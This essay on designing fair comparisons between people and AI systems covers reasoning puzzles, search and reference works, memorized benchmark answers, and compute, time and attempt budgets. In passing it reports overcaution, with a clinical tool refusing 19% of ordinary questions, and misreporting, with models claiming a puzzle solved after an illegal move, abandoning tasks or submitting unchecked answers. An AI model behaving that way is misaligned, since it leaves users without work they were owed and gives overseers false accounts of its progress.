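Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the test had instead measured the models' ability to type out long answers. He asked several models to write a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a firm result. The models did not need to run the program, so he changed the form of the answer without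 giving them a tool.

Lawsen also pointed out that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, it has less than a 37% chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an error. He argued that some models cut their lists short on purpose, with remarks that the full answer would be too long.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This is a good answer to the claim that the models ran out of space. It also suggests that a constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the failures. If a model completed the 31 moves for five disks 95% of the time and kept the same error rate per move, it would complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 66% of the time and would rarely fail before move 40. The models did much worse than that, so each move seems to have become harder as the puzzle grew.

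One experiment is consistent with both positions. When the researchers put the correct algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same problem size. They apparently had trouble carrying out the method, which Lawsen's programs suggest they already knew. The disagreement is then mostly over whether reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of steps without error. Shojaee and colleagues explicitly say it does, while Lawsen regards this as mechanical.

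Lawsen was clearly right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the study had counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The length of the answer and accumulated typing errors can't easily explain that failure.

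#### What would a fair human test look like?

Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the puzzles, so their results cannot show that people reason better than the models. A human baseline would depend heavily on the equipment people were given. In the Tower of Hanoi, real disks show the player the current position at every step and make most illegal moves obvious. A model that only writes a list of moves has no such help. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example with seven disks, which take at least 127 moves. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, made its first illegal move at step 23 by putting disk 5 on top of disk 3, but it continued and wrote at step 63 that the puzzle was solved.

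| Task with the Tower of Hanoi | What it mainly tests | Person's equipment | Model's equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all the moves | Keeping track of positions without error | Pen and paper | Text only |
| Make the moves one at a time | Choosing the next move | Real disks | A simulator that reports the position and rejects illegal moves |
| Write a program | Knowing and expressing the method | A text editor, with no way to run code | Text only |

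A person solving the puzzle in her head would be a poor match for any of these, because she would have to remember her earlier moves, while the model can refer back to its own in its context. A tester cannot prevent the model from using written working on the first task, because the list of moves is both its answer and its working. To compare people and models without written working, a tester would need a question with a short answer, such as where a certain disk is after 40 moves of the standard solution.

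## Testing with and without search and reference works

Unlike a program, which works out a result from what the question already contains, search brings in text that other people wrote, and that text sometimes includes the answer. A score obtained with search is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester knows what the test-taker found.

### Facts, methods and answers

Search can supply three different things. In the savings question from earlier sections, they would look like this:

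- **A missing fact.** Suppose the question named a bank and mentioned only its "standard annual fee". The test-taker would have to look up the £20, and would then set up and solve the problem as before.
- **A method.** A page on compound interest might give a formula for accounts with a yearly fee. For this account, it says that the balance after *n* years is 2,209.46 × 1.037ⁿ + 540.54. With a calculator, the test-taker can solve for *n* directly (19.3, so 20 years) without understanding where the formula comes from.
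- **The answer.** Someone might have posted the question on a homework forum and received the reply "20 years".

If the claim is about setting up problems, a missing fact is incidental, and both the AI system and the human test-takers can look it up. Looking up the formula bypasses most of what the question tests, which is finding the right procedure. A copied answer makes the question useless for almost any claim, since it shows only that the test-taker can find a web page.

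Finding existing answers is a large part of many jobs, but people discuss well-known benchmark questions online far more than they discuss one company's problems. A system that gets its score by copying answers would therefore probably do worse at work than on the test.

### Detecting copied answers

The search log is the most direct way to check whether a search turned up the test question or its official answer. A harness can save every query and every page the model receives, and the tester can then search those pages for the wording of either.

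Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without search and 55 with it. For 12 of the questions, the logs show that it opened a page containing the answer. It got all 12 right with search, but only 4 of them without. Copying could explain up to 8 of the 15 extra correct answers. On the other 88 questions, search still raised the number of correct answers from 36 to 43, or from 41% to 49%.

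A log of the pages a model opened may not show whether the model copied an answer or worked it out. The tester's text search may miss a page that words the answer differently, and a model that opened a page with the answer may still have solved the problem itself.

Testers can also block the sites that carry the questions and run the test again. A fall in the score suggests copying, but the blocked sites may also have supplied legitimate facts and methods. To check this, testers can include similar questions that have never been online. If the model's score on those falls just as much, the sites provided useful information besides the answers. Blocking also fails if other sites have copied the questions.

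The safest option is to write new questions and let the model search only a stored copy of the web from before they were written. That copy cannot contain answers written for those questions, although it may contain the solution to a very similar one. With live search, this protection ends as soon as somebody posts the questions.

People with web access need the same checks. Microsoft barred the physicians in its diagnostic study from searching partly because the case reports were online. A tester who allows search can record the participants' browsing and apply the same rules to their logs and the AI system's.

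### What a reference work is worth to people

Medical certification boards had to consider open-book exams long before such exams became relevant to AI benchmarks. Internal medicine specialists in the United States take regular exams to keep their certification, and some complained that a closed-book exam doesn't reflect how they treat patients. In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 825 physicians to take a trial exam with or without the medical reference UpToDate, and with either the usual time or 15 extra minutes.

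Physicians took an average of 79 seconds per question without access to UpToDate and 110 seconds with access to it. According to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), they opened UpToDate for 45% of the questions. If all the extra time went on those questions, each lookup took a little over a minute.

Kuehn (2017), reporting for Medscape, gives the time limits as 2 hours and 2 hours 15 minutes. These limits must apply to each half of the 120-question exam, because 120 questions at 110 seconds each take about 3 hours 40 minutes. Physicians without UpToDate finished each half in about 79 minutes on average, well within the shorter limit. Those with UpToDate took about 110 minutes. Only 54% of the physicians surveyed said they had enough time to look things up. A tester who gives people a reference work but keeps a tight time limit may underestimate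 its value.

The American Board of Internal Medicine, which ran the trial, concluded that an open-book exam would probably have little effect on the pass rate, and said that physicians' own knowledge "still mattered" (ABIM, 2017). Scores could rise even if the pass rate stayed the same, since physicians who would have passed anyway could gain points.

Access to UpToDate had its clearest effect on how well the questions separated stronger physicians from weaker ones. Lipner and colleagues' measure of this rose from 0.34 to 0.39, and Kuehn reports that the more skilled physicians gained more from UpToDate. A physician who already suspects the right disease probably has a better idea of what to look up. The benefit of a reference work, H1 − H0 in the earlier notation, can therefore differ between groups, and an estimate from specialists may not hold for students. The physicians were volunteers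 taking an exam that did not count, so they may have tried less hard than usual.

#### A larger gain among students

Imperial College London had to move its exams online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and let students use the internet. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared that year's exam for second-year medical students with the closed-book exam of 2019, and sorted the questions by what they tested. The average score was 72.1% in 2019 and 85.7% in 2020.

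| Average score per question | Closed book, 2019 | With internet, 2020 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | 73.0% | 88.7% | 15.7 points |
| Understanding or applying an idea | 70.4% | 84.4% | 14.0 points |

Davies and colleagues had predicted a larger gain on factual questions and found one, but the difference was less than 2 points. Either students found methods and answers online as well as facts, or something other than the internet raised all the scores. The second explanation is a serious possibility because different students took the two exams, which shared only 16 of their 128 questions, and nobody supervised the students in 2020, so some may have conferred. Final-year students at the same school also switched to open-book exams that year, and their median mark did not change.

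#### Which reference people use

"Web access" can also cover resources of very different quality. In *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource*, Cook, Enders and colleagues (2014) gave 59 clinicians two questions about heart conditions. Each clinician answered one using AskMayoExpert, a concise reference produced by their employer, the Mayo Clinic, and the other using any other websites they liked. On the first question, 90% of those using AskMayoExpert answered correctly, compared with 48% of those using other sites. On the second, the figures were 83% and 53%.

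Two questions are a very small sample, and the reference may happen to have covered them unusually well. Still, everyone in the study had the web, and the choice of website made a difference of 30 to 42 points. Of the 11 clinicians who used other sites and were at least 80% sure of their answer to the first question, 6 were wrong. An audit sheet should therefore name the references people could use, and a tester should let them practice with any unfamiliar ones.

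#### Effects on practice

An employer will care more about whether reference works improve patient care than about exam scores. *Impact of Clinicians' Use of Electronic Knowledge Resources* (Maggio, Aakre and colleagues, 2019) combines the results of studies published between 2003 and 2016. It expresses each effect in standard deviations, the usual unit for combining studies that measured different things.

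Access to a reference improved clinicians' decisions, such as which tests and treatments they ordered, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average clinician with the reference would do better than about 68% of clinicians without it. The effect on patients was smaller, at 0.19 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies, only 5 of the 25 were randomized, and 10 had potential conflicts of interest, so these averages are rough.

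The same review found an effect of 0.41 on tests of knowledge, but this was not statistically significant. Maggio and colleagues included only tests that clinicians took without the reference, after a period of using it. These tests measured what clinicians had learned from the reference, not what they could do with it open, so the effect is not an estimate of H1 − H0.

### People with the web against models without it

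Some well-known benchmarks reverse the usual imbalance by giving the people web access and the model none, so a win for the model is especially persuasive.

In GPQA, the skilled people from outside each field had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour per question on average, yet scored only 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. If these people knew the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guessed the rest, then

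*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.34,

and *k* is 12%. They had no score without the web, but they could hardly have done worse than guessing, so the web raised their score by at most about 9 points. This says little about the value of search in general, because the writers of GPQA set out to make questions that search would not solve.

The comparison with experts is less clear. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 96.3% on Diamond, a subset of 198 especially difficult questions, and mentions 65% for experts. But LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, lists the experts' score as 65% on GPQA and 81.3% on Diamond. With the Diamond figure, GPT-6 Astra's lead is 15 points rather than 31. The 81.3% may itself be somewhat too high for experts in general, because GPQA's creators used these experts' answers to help select the subset.

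#### Expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Its human baseline comes from expert virologists who could use the web. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the virologists scored 21.1% on the questions without images, while a language model called Beam scored 52%. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Beam for third place among the 13 models tested.

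The experts could know a lot about virology and still score low, because answers must match exactly and get no credit for being partly right. If a question asks which of five statements are true, a virologist who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right only 24% of the time. The models are scored by the same rule, so it doesn't explain Beam's lead.

The report also covers a similar test on human pathogens, on which Beam scored 61% and the median expert scored below 31%. The experts should have had an advantage, because they answered only questions from their own specialties while Beam answered all of them. These results are good evidence that models outperform individual specialists at answering written questions about laboratory work, but they don't show that the models could carry out the experiments.

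#### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions that specialists in many subjects wrote to test AI systems. Developers often publish a model's scores both with and without tools. "With tools" usually covers running code as well as searching, so the difference between the scores does not show how much search helped. A developer would need a run with search as the only tool to measure that.

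The exam was also published without a human baseline like GPQA's. Nobody is an expert in all its subjects, so a useful baseline would have to come from specialists answering questions in their own fields, with their usual references. Without such a baseline, rising scores show that models are improving but not that they have overtaken people.

### Is a model without search taking a closed-book test?

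A model that beats virologists with web access must have learned the relevant material somewhere, most likely from text. Some people would say that this training amounts to having reference works available during the test.

The model's test is arguably closed-book, because the model can't open documents during it. It has to rely on what it retained and can't check details it half remembers. Human exams are classified the same way. The clinicians in Maggio and colleagues' review had used a reference for some time before they took a knowledge test without it, and that test was still closed-book.

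The argument against treating closed-book tests of models and people as equivalent is that models can memorize far more text. A closed-book exam works partly because nobody can memorize everything, so candidates have to understand the subject well enough to work out what they have forgotten. A model may have trained on more medical text than a physician could read in a lifetime, and can sometimes reproduce passages almost word for word. Removing its search tool therefore tests its understanding less than removing a student's books tests the student's.

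Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. A model would have the same broad knowledge on the job, so an employer has no reason to discount it. But a researcher studying reasoning has reason to discount that knowledge, and needs questions that nobody could answer from memory alone.

The label "closed-book" is wrong if the model's training text included the test questions and their answers. GPT-6 Astra's score on GPQA Diamond is a possible sign of this. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the benchmark's questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra's score means that it missed only about 7 questions. If the estimate is right, the model gave the official answer to at least 9 of the 16 invalid questions, while guessing would give about 4.

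Memorized answers would explain that, but so would an estimate that is too high, or invalid questions in which one option still looks best. A tester could check for memorization by changing the invalid questions so that a different option looks best. A model that still picks the old official answer has probably memorized it.

Removing search cannot stop a model from recalling test answers it learned in training. New questions can, and they also prevent the model from copying answers from the web. For a fair comparison, the questions should be newer than both the model's training text and the web pages it can search.

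### Retrieval need not raise the score

Companies also sell AI systems built around retrieval. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, for example, look up medical literature and reference articles before answering a physician's question. In June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues reported in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that both did worse than three general models.

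The study used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 500 health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, and 100 questions that clinicians had asked during their work. Twelve clinicians graded the answers to the last set from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote each one. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores on the first two sets, and the study's *Peer Review File* gives the clinicians' ratings.

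| System | Licensing questions | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The researchers enabled search for the general models too, according to their replies in the *Peer Review File*. All five systems could look things up, so the study compares different models with different search tools, and its results are not evidence that retrieval makes medical AI worse. The study shows that building a system around medical references does not guarantee a better score than a strong general model. To measure what the references add, a tester would have to run the same model with and without them.

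#### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer pointed out that the researchers had used the clinical tools through a web page but the general models through a programming interface. The web pages may add hidden instructions or shorten the answers. The researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no other access. That is a fair defense, but the difference could still affect the comparison.

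The reviewers also worried about HealthBench because OpenAI had made it, one OpenAI model had graded all the answers, and a different OpenAI model had scored highest. The researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of the same three general models they were testing. A reviewer still found this circular, and the researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence.

The licensing questions and HealthBench are also public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training or, because their search was on, found them during the test. The researchers added the clinicians' questions partly to address the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. Those questions had never been public, so the models could not have copied the answers from the web either. The general models still came out ahead on them.

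The clinicians' ratings also have weaknesses. The questions came from staff use of a version of GPT that a New York hospital system provides, so they may overrepresent the kinds of question that physicians already like to ask a general model. Graders often differed by a point on the same answer, although all 12 preferred the general models overall.

A low rating did not always mean missing knowledge. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, and the researchers suggest that its weakness was communication. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the questions. If graders gave each refusal the lowest mark, the answers it did give averaged about 3.7, roughly level with the general models. A physician who needs an answer will rightly count refusals against the tool, but they are weak evidence of whether its references were useful.

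Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) that the makers of both clinical tools rejected the study. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked the journal to retract the paper, while Oermann stood by the results and the disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed general models, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

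Adam Rodman, a physician who took no part in the study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for second opinions on difficult cases. If other physicians divide their questions the same way, one average score won't show which kinds of questions retrieval helps with. A tester could report two scores for each system, one for questions that depend on a fact the system can look up and one for questions that require it to interpret the facts.

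## Matching time, computation and number of attempts

A tester can give people and an AI system the same calculator or library of articles. Giving them the same amount of time is harder, because a harness can run a hundred copies of a model at once, which may add up to a hundred hours of machine work in one hour.

### Why equal hours are not equal effort

AlphaProof, one of the Google DeepMind systems behind the 28-point score on the 2024 IMO problems, took up to three days on a problem. Contestants have an hour and a half per problem on average, so AlphaProof's longest run was 48 times as long.

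The gold-level models of 2025 kept to the contestants' limit of four and a half hours per session, but this matched only the clock time. If a search for a proof divides evenly among machines, a company can finish three days of work in four and a half hours by using 16 times as many machines, with the same total computation. Some work can't be divided this way because one step of an argument depends on the step before it. Without figures for computing power, an outsider cannot tell how much of the speed-up came from better models and how much from more hardware.

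The same is true of people. Sixteen mathematicians who each work for four and a half hours put in 72 hours in total, so it would be unfair to compare them with one student who has the same deadline.

### Four ways to match the two sides

| Match on | What both sides get | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | The same deadline | How many copies of the model ran |
| Money | The same spending on wages or on computing | Changes in prices and pay |
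| Attempts | The same number of submitted answers | Drafts that the system discarded before it submitted |
| Final level | As much time as still raises the score | How long each side took, and what it cost |

Giving the system and the human the same clock time is right when meeting a deadline is part of the job, as it is for an interpreter or an emergency-room doctor. If the system can meet the deadline only by running on a thousand machines, an employer will also want to know the price.

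For a claim about replacing workers, it is usually best to match the AI and the human on how much money they cost. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* valued people's work at $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a certain grade of engineer at Google. At that rate, more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. An employer could have paid for several more AI attempts at most of these tasks and still saved money.

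Matching the number of attempts suits exams and contests, where the rules already set how many answers each entrant may submit. It needs a clear definition of an attempt, though. In the MathArena test on the 2025 IMO, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 32 candidate solutions for each one it submitted.

To test a claim about ability, the tester should usually give each side enough time that more wouldn't help, then compare their results, because a slow reader may understand a proof as well as a fast one. The tester should still limit the number of submissions, since otherwise repeated guessing can make up for a lack of ability. On the AIME, for example, anyone with 1,000 submissions per problem could get full marks by trying every whole number from 0 to 999.

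### How the leader can change with the budget

A single pair of scores shows which side was ahead at one budget. To see how the ranking depends on the budget, testers can save each side's work at intervals, grade every saved version and plot the scores as two curves.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did this for a task that takes experts several days. The test-taker reads a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its experiments without using the original code. The score is the weighted share of requirements met, from a long list that one of the paper's authors helped write.

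Eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each. OpenAI's o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours, and the researchers graded its progress after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. It led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. People gained little in the early hours, perhaps because they were still trying to understand the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. On the three papers where the human attempts lasted 48 hours, people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

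Anyone who had stopped the clock after six hours would have reported a win for AI.

The human curve follows the best of three attempts, since only the strongest of the three continued after one week, whereas o1's curve is an average over three runs. A typical participant would probably have overtaken o1 later than the best one did. People could also spread their hours over four weeks, which let them sleep on a problem, and they could use AI assistants.

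#### Hours or dollars

Converting these hours into money matters less than one might expect. Starace and colleagues estimate that 12 hours of o1 cost about $400 per paper, so 36 hours would cost around $1,200. At METR's rate, the 24 hours that people needed to catch up would cost about $3,400, so people would take the lead at around that amount on a graph of score against spending.

By then, o1 could have had another $2,200 for a longer run, but its score had been nearly flat since the first hour. Once one side has stopped improving, the exchange rate between human and machine time has little effect on who finishes ahead. (The money might have done more good if it had paid for separate runs, from which o1 submitted the best.)

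A flat curve can also come from the harness. Most of the models that Starace and colleagues tested often stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they could not solve. The researchers then removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work in small steps. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's average score over all 20 papers in the benchmark rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while the average for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. A time limit therefore gives only the maximum time a system could work, and the system may stop much sooner.

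#### Newer models on long tasks

RE-Bench, an earlier set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, showed the same pattern as PaperBench, with AI agents ahead on short time budgets and people ahead on long ones. Both results involve models from 2024.

METR later ran newer models on the RE-Bench tasks and counted a run as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

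| Model | Runs that reached the human average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% |
| o1 | 7% |
| o4-mini | 27% |
| o3 | 40% |

If human scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the human runs would also reach that average. On that assumption, o3 was close to people who had a full working day, about four months after OpenAI released the version of o1 in PaperBench. The result shows that the time people need to overtake AI can change a lot in a few months, so a crossover point from 2024 is a poor guide to current systems. It doesn't show who would lead after several days.

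### Pathologists with and without a time limit

People's scores can also depend heavily on how much time they have. In CAMELYON16, a competition whose results were published in 2017, 32 algorithms and 12 pathologists examined 129 digital slides of lymph nodes for breast cancer that had spread. The main score, AUC, is the chance that a test-taker rates a random slide with cancer as more suspicious than a random slide without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

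| Test-taker | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.994 |
| Average of the five best algorithms | 0.960 |
| Pathologists with a time limit, average | 0.810 |
| Pathologists without a time limit | 0.966 or 0.943 |

Two later reviews give different values for the last figure. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* gives 0.966, and *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases* gives 0.943. With either value, removing the time limit closes most of the best algorithm's 0.184 lead over the time-limited pathologists. It closes 0.156 (85%) of the lead if the figure is 0.966, and 0.133 (72%) if it is 0.943.

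These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the score without a time limit apparently comes from one person, who may simply have been better than the rest. There were 12 pathologists according to one review, and 11 had a time limit according to the other. The one without a limit scored higher than all the pathologists with a limit, whose best score was 0.884.

The algorithm's score of 0.994 somewhat overstates its performance because it is the highest of 32 scores on the same slides, and the top score among so many usually owes something to luck. The average of the five best algorithms is within about 0.02 of the score of the pathologist who had no time limit, whichever review's figure is used.

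The right human score depends on the claim. The score without a time limit is better for testing whether algorithms can recognize cancer as well as pathologists can. A hospital that wants to know how the two would compare in routine practice needs scores from pathologists with their ordinary workload, which may allow more or less time than the competition did.

### What extra attempts add

Suppose a system has a chance *p* of solving a problem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

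1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system has a *p* = 0.3 chance of solving a task on each attempt and makes *n* = 8 independent attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The chance that at least one draft is correct is therefore about 94%, even though a single attempt usually fails.

#### Recognizing the right attempt

The system can score 94% only if someone or something picks out the correct draft. If it submits one of its eight drafts at random, it is still right 30% of the time.

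Most methods of choosing fall between these extremes. Suppose a checker approves 90% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones, and the system submits a random approved draft. Of every 100 drafts, 30 are correct, and the checker approves 27 of them along with 14 of the 70 wrong ones. So 27 of the 41 approved drafts, or 66%, are correct. With eight drafts, the system scores about 65%, and generating more would not raise its score above 66%.

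In some fields, answers can be checked almost perfectly. Software can verify a proof written in a formal language, and programming contests run submissions against hidden tests. A diagnosis can't be checked as reliably until the patient's real condition becomes clear, so the system has to rely on its own judgment or on a vote among its drafts.

Voting works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. On the savings question, if a model were right only 30% of the time but its wrong answers were scattered, voting would still select the correct answer, "20 years". But if 40% of its drafts leave out the fee, voting will select "17 years", and more drafts will make that error more certain.

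The formula also applies to people. For example, the pooled score of the five Soohak teams is a best-of-five score with a perfect checker.

#### Attempts that fail together

The formula can badly overestimate the benefit of extra attempts if a tester puts in an average score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a model much weaker than today's best, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. It solved six problems, or 12.5%, in each run. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, two independent runs would together solve about 11 different problems on average, but these two solved eight.

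Problems differ in difficulty, so a model tends to succeed and fail on the same ones each time. The two runs also used different software, so their results may have differed more than they would have with the same software.

A hypothetical benchmark shows how this produces a plateau. Suppose the system has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one fifth of the benchmark, a 10% chance for each in another three tenths, and no chance for the rest, and that a perfect checker picks the best attempt.

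| Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 8 | 37% |
| 64 | 50% |

A person who scores 40% beats this system when it has eight attempts but loses to it when it has 64. Beyond 64, even a million attempts would add almost nothing to the system's score. Here the AI starts behind and catches up later, but the reverse happened in PaperBench, so a larger budget does not consistently favor either side.

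### One submission against fifty

Comparisons can also give people more attempts than the AI system. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) compared the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with the official results. It averaged the model's scores over 81 runs per problem, at medium reasoning effort.

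| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Average contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner Challenge (2022) | 67.0 | 38.4 |
| Message (2024) | 30.9 | 37 to 38 |
| Migrations (2025) | 24.9 | 37 to 38 |

In each run, GPT-5.5 had one submission and no feedback. Contestants had five hours for three problems and could submit up to 50 times per problem. After each submission, they saw which parts of the problem they had solved. Their final score was the sum of their best results on each part, so a contestant could solve one part with her third program and another with her tenth. GPT-5.5 had to solve every part with one program, without seeing it run.

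On Migrations, most of the model's runs scored 20 points or slightly more, but 28 of the 81 did better. If the system could submit eight times and keep its best score, and each submission had the same 28-in-81 chance of doing better, at least one would do so about 97% of the time. This probably still underestimates the value of the contestants' rule, because a person who sees where a program failed can repair it instead of starting again.

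GPT-5.5's losses on two of the three problems are therefore weak evidence that it is worse than the average contestant. Its win on Prisoner Challenge would normally be stronger evidence, since it won with far fewer attempts. But all three problems are older than the model's training data, and Alarifi and Alam note that solutions to Prisoner Challenge, the 2022 problem, had the most time to spread online. They present the human scores as context and say that this was not a head-to-head test.

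### One model on two budgets

A recent test by Epoch AI shows what a single model can do with a larger budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

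Four of the five models tested solved none of the conjectures, and the fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two. After further attempts with larger budgets and some changes to its setup, GPT-6 Astra had solved five in total.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
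| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Extra attempts were unnecessary for problems 74 and 126 but probably important for 548 and 571. If the true chance of solving each of those two in one attempt is about one in three, a single attempt will usually fail, while at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. The 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures produced no solutions.

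All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. GPT-6 Astra therefore solved two and a half times as many conjectures for about 11 times the cost, although some of the money was spent on solving the same ones again. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that the model's score is still 2 of 68, because the extra attempts did not follow a fixed protocol. That is the right policy for comparing models, since no extra money was spent on the other four. The figure of 5 of 68 is more relevant to a claim about what GPT-6 Astra can do by any means.

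#### A solution that cost too much

When systems are matched on money, the score can depend on which prices are used. GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, during the benchmark run. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the harness used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, which put the cost of the disproof at $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. At the older prices, the same work would have earned 3 of 68.

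The wrong prices may also have changed how the model worked, because it could check how much money it had left. When it had really spent $300, the harness still showed about $140 remaining.

If a tester reports the number of tokens as well as the cost, readers can recalculate the score when prices change.

#### The missing human budget

At METR's hourly rate, $300 would pay for about two hours of a person's time, and no one would expect a mathematician to settle one of these conjectures that quickly. GPT-6 Astra looks far better than people in that comparison, but the human score was zero by design, whatever the budget, because Bloom picked the conjectures from among those that people had failed to solve. Hundreds of Erdős's other problems already had solutions, so they could not appear on the list.

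These results are good evidence that a model can solve some mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is a better mathematician than the people who worked on those problems. To test that, a tester would need to use problems that neither side had seen and give mathematicians months instead of hours.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures on the list by October 29, 2026, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI keeps solutions found outside its protocol separate from the models' scores.

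### What METR's time horizon matches

METR's time horizon combines human time and AI performance in one number without giving people and AI systems the same budget. The time people take to complete a task measures its difficulty, and the AI system's success rate measures its performance. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR fits a curve to the model's results. If *t* is the time people need for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

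1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. If o3's was five times shorter, it could do tasks that take people 22 minutes 80% of the time, and the same curve would give it a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

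#### Tools but not time

People and AI agents used the same platform and, according to METR, had the same affordances, which avoids the main problem with unaided baselines.

METR doesn't match the AI system's running time or cost to the human's. With a horizon of 110 minutes, o3 might finish a 110-minute task in five minutes or in five hours, so the horizon doesn't show how long o3 worked or how long it could work without help. METR set token limits high enough that most models stopped improving well before reaching them, so in terms of the four ways of matching, the AI side is close to its final level. This applies only to long single runs, because METR averaged about eight runs per task instead of keeping the best. It notes that choosing the best of several attempts can raise scores substantially on some of these tasks.

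#### Whose time counts

The human times come only from successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks. METR left out the failures partly because people often gave up for reasons that had little to do with difficulty, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded moving on to an easier task. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the slowest people tend to be among those who fail, so METR believes it may underestimate the models.

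METR also calculated a time horizon for the people, including their failures. It was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. By that measure, o3 had already passed them. METR considers the human figure artificially low, for the reasons above, and advises against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. But models also give up early. In 16 of the 32 failed o1 runs that METR examined, the model had abandoned the task or submitted an answer without checking it.

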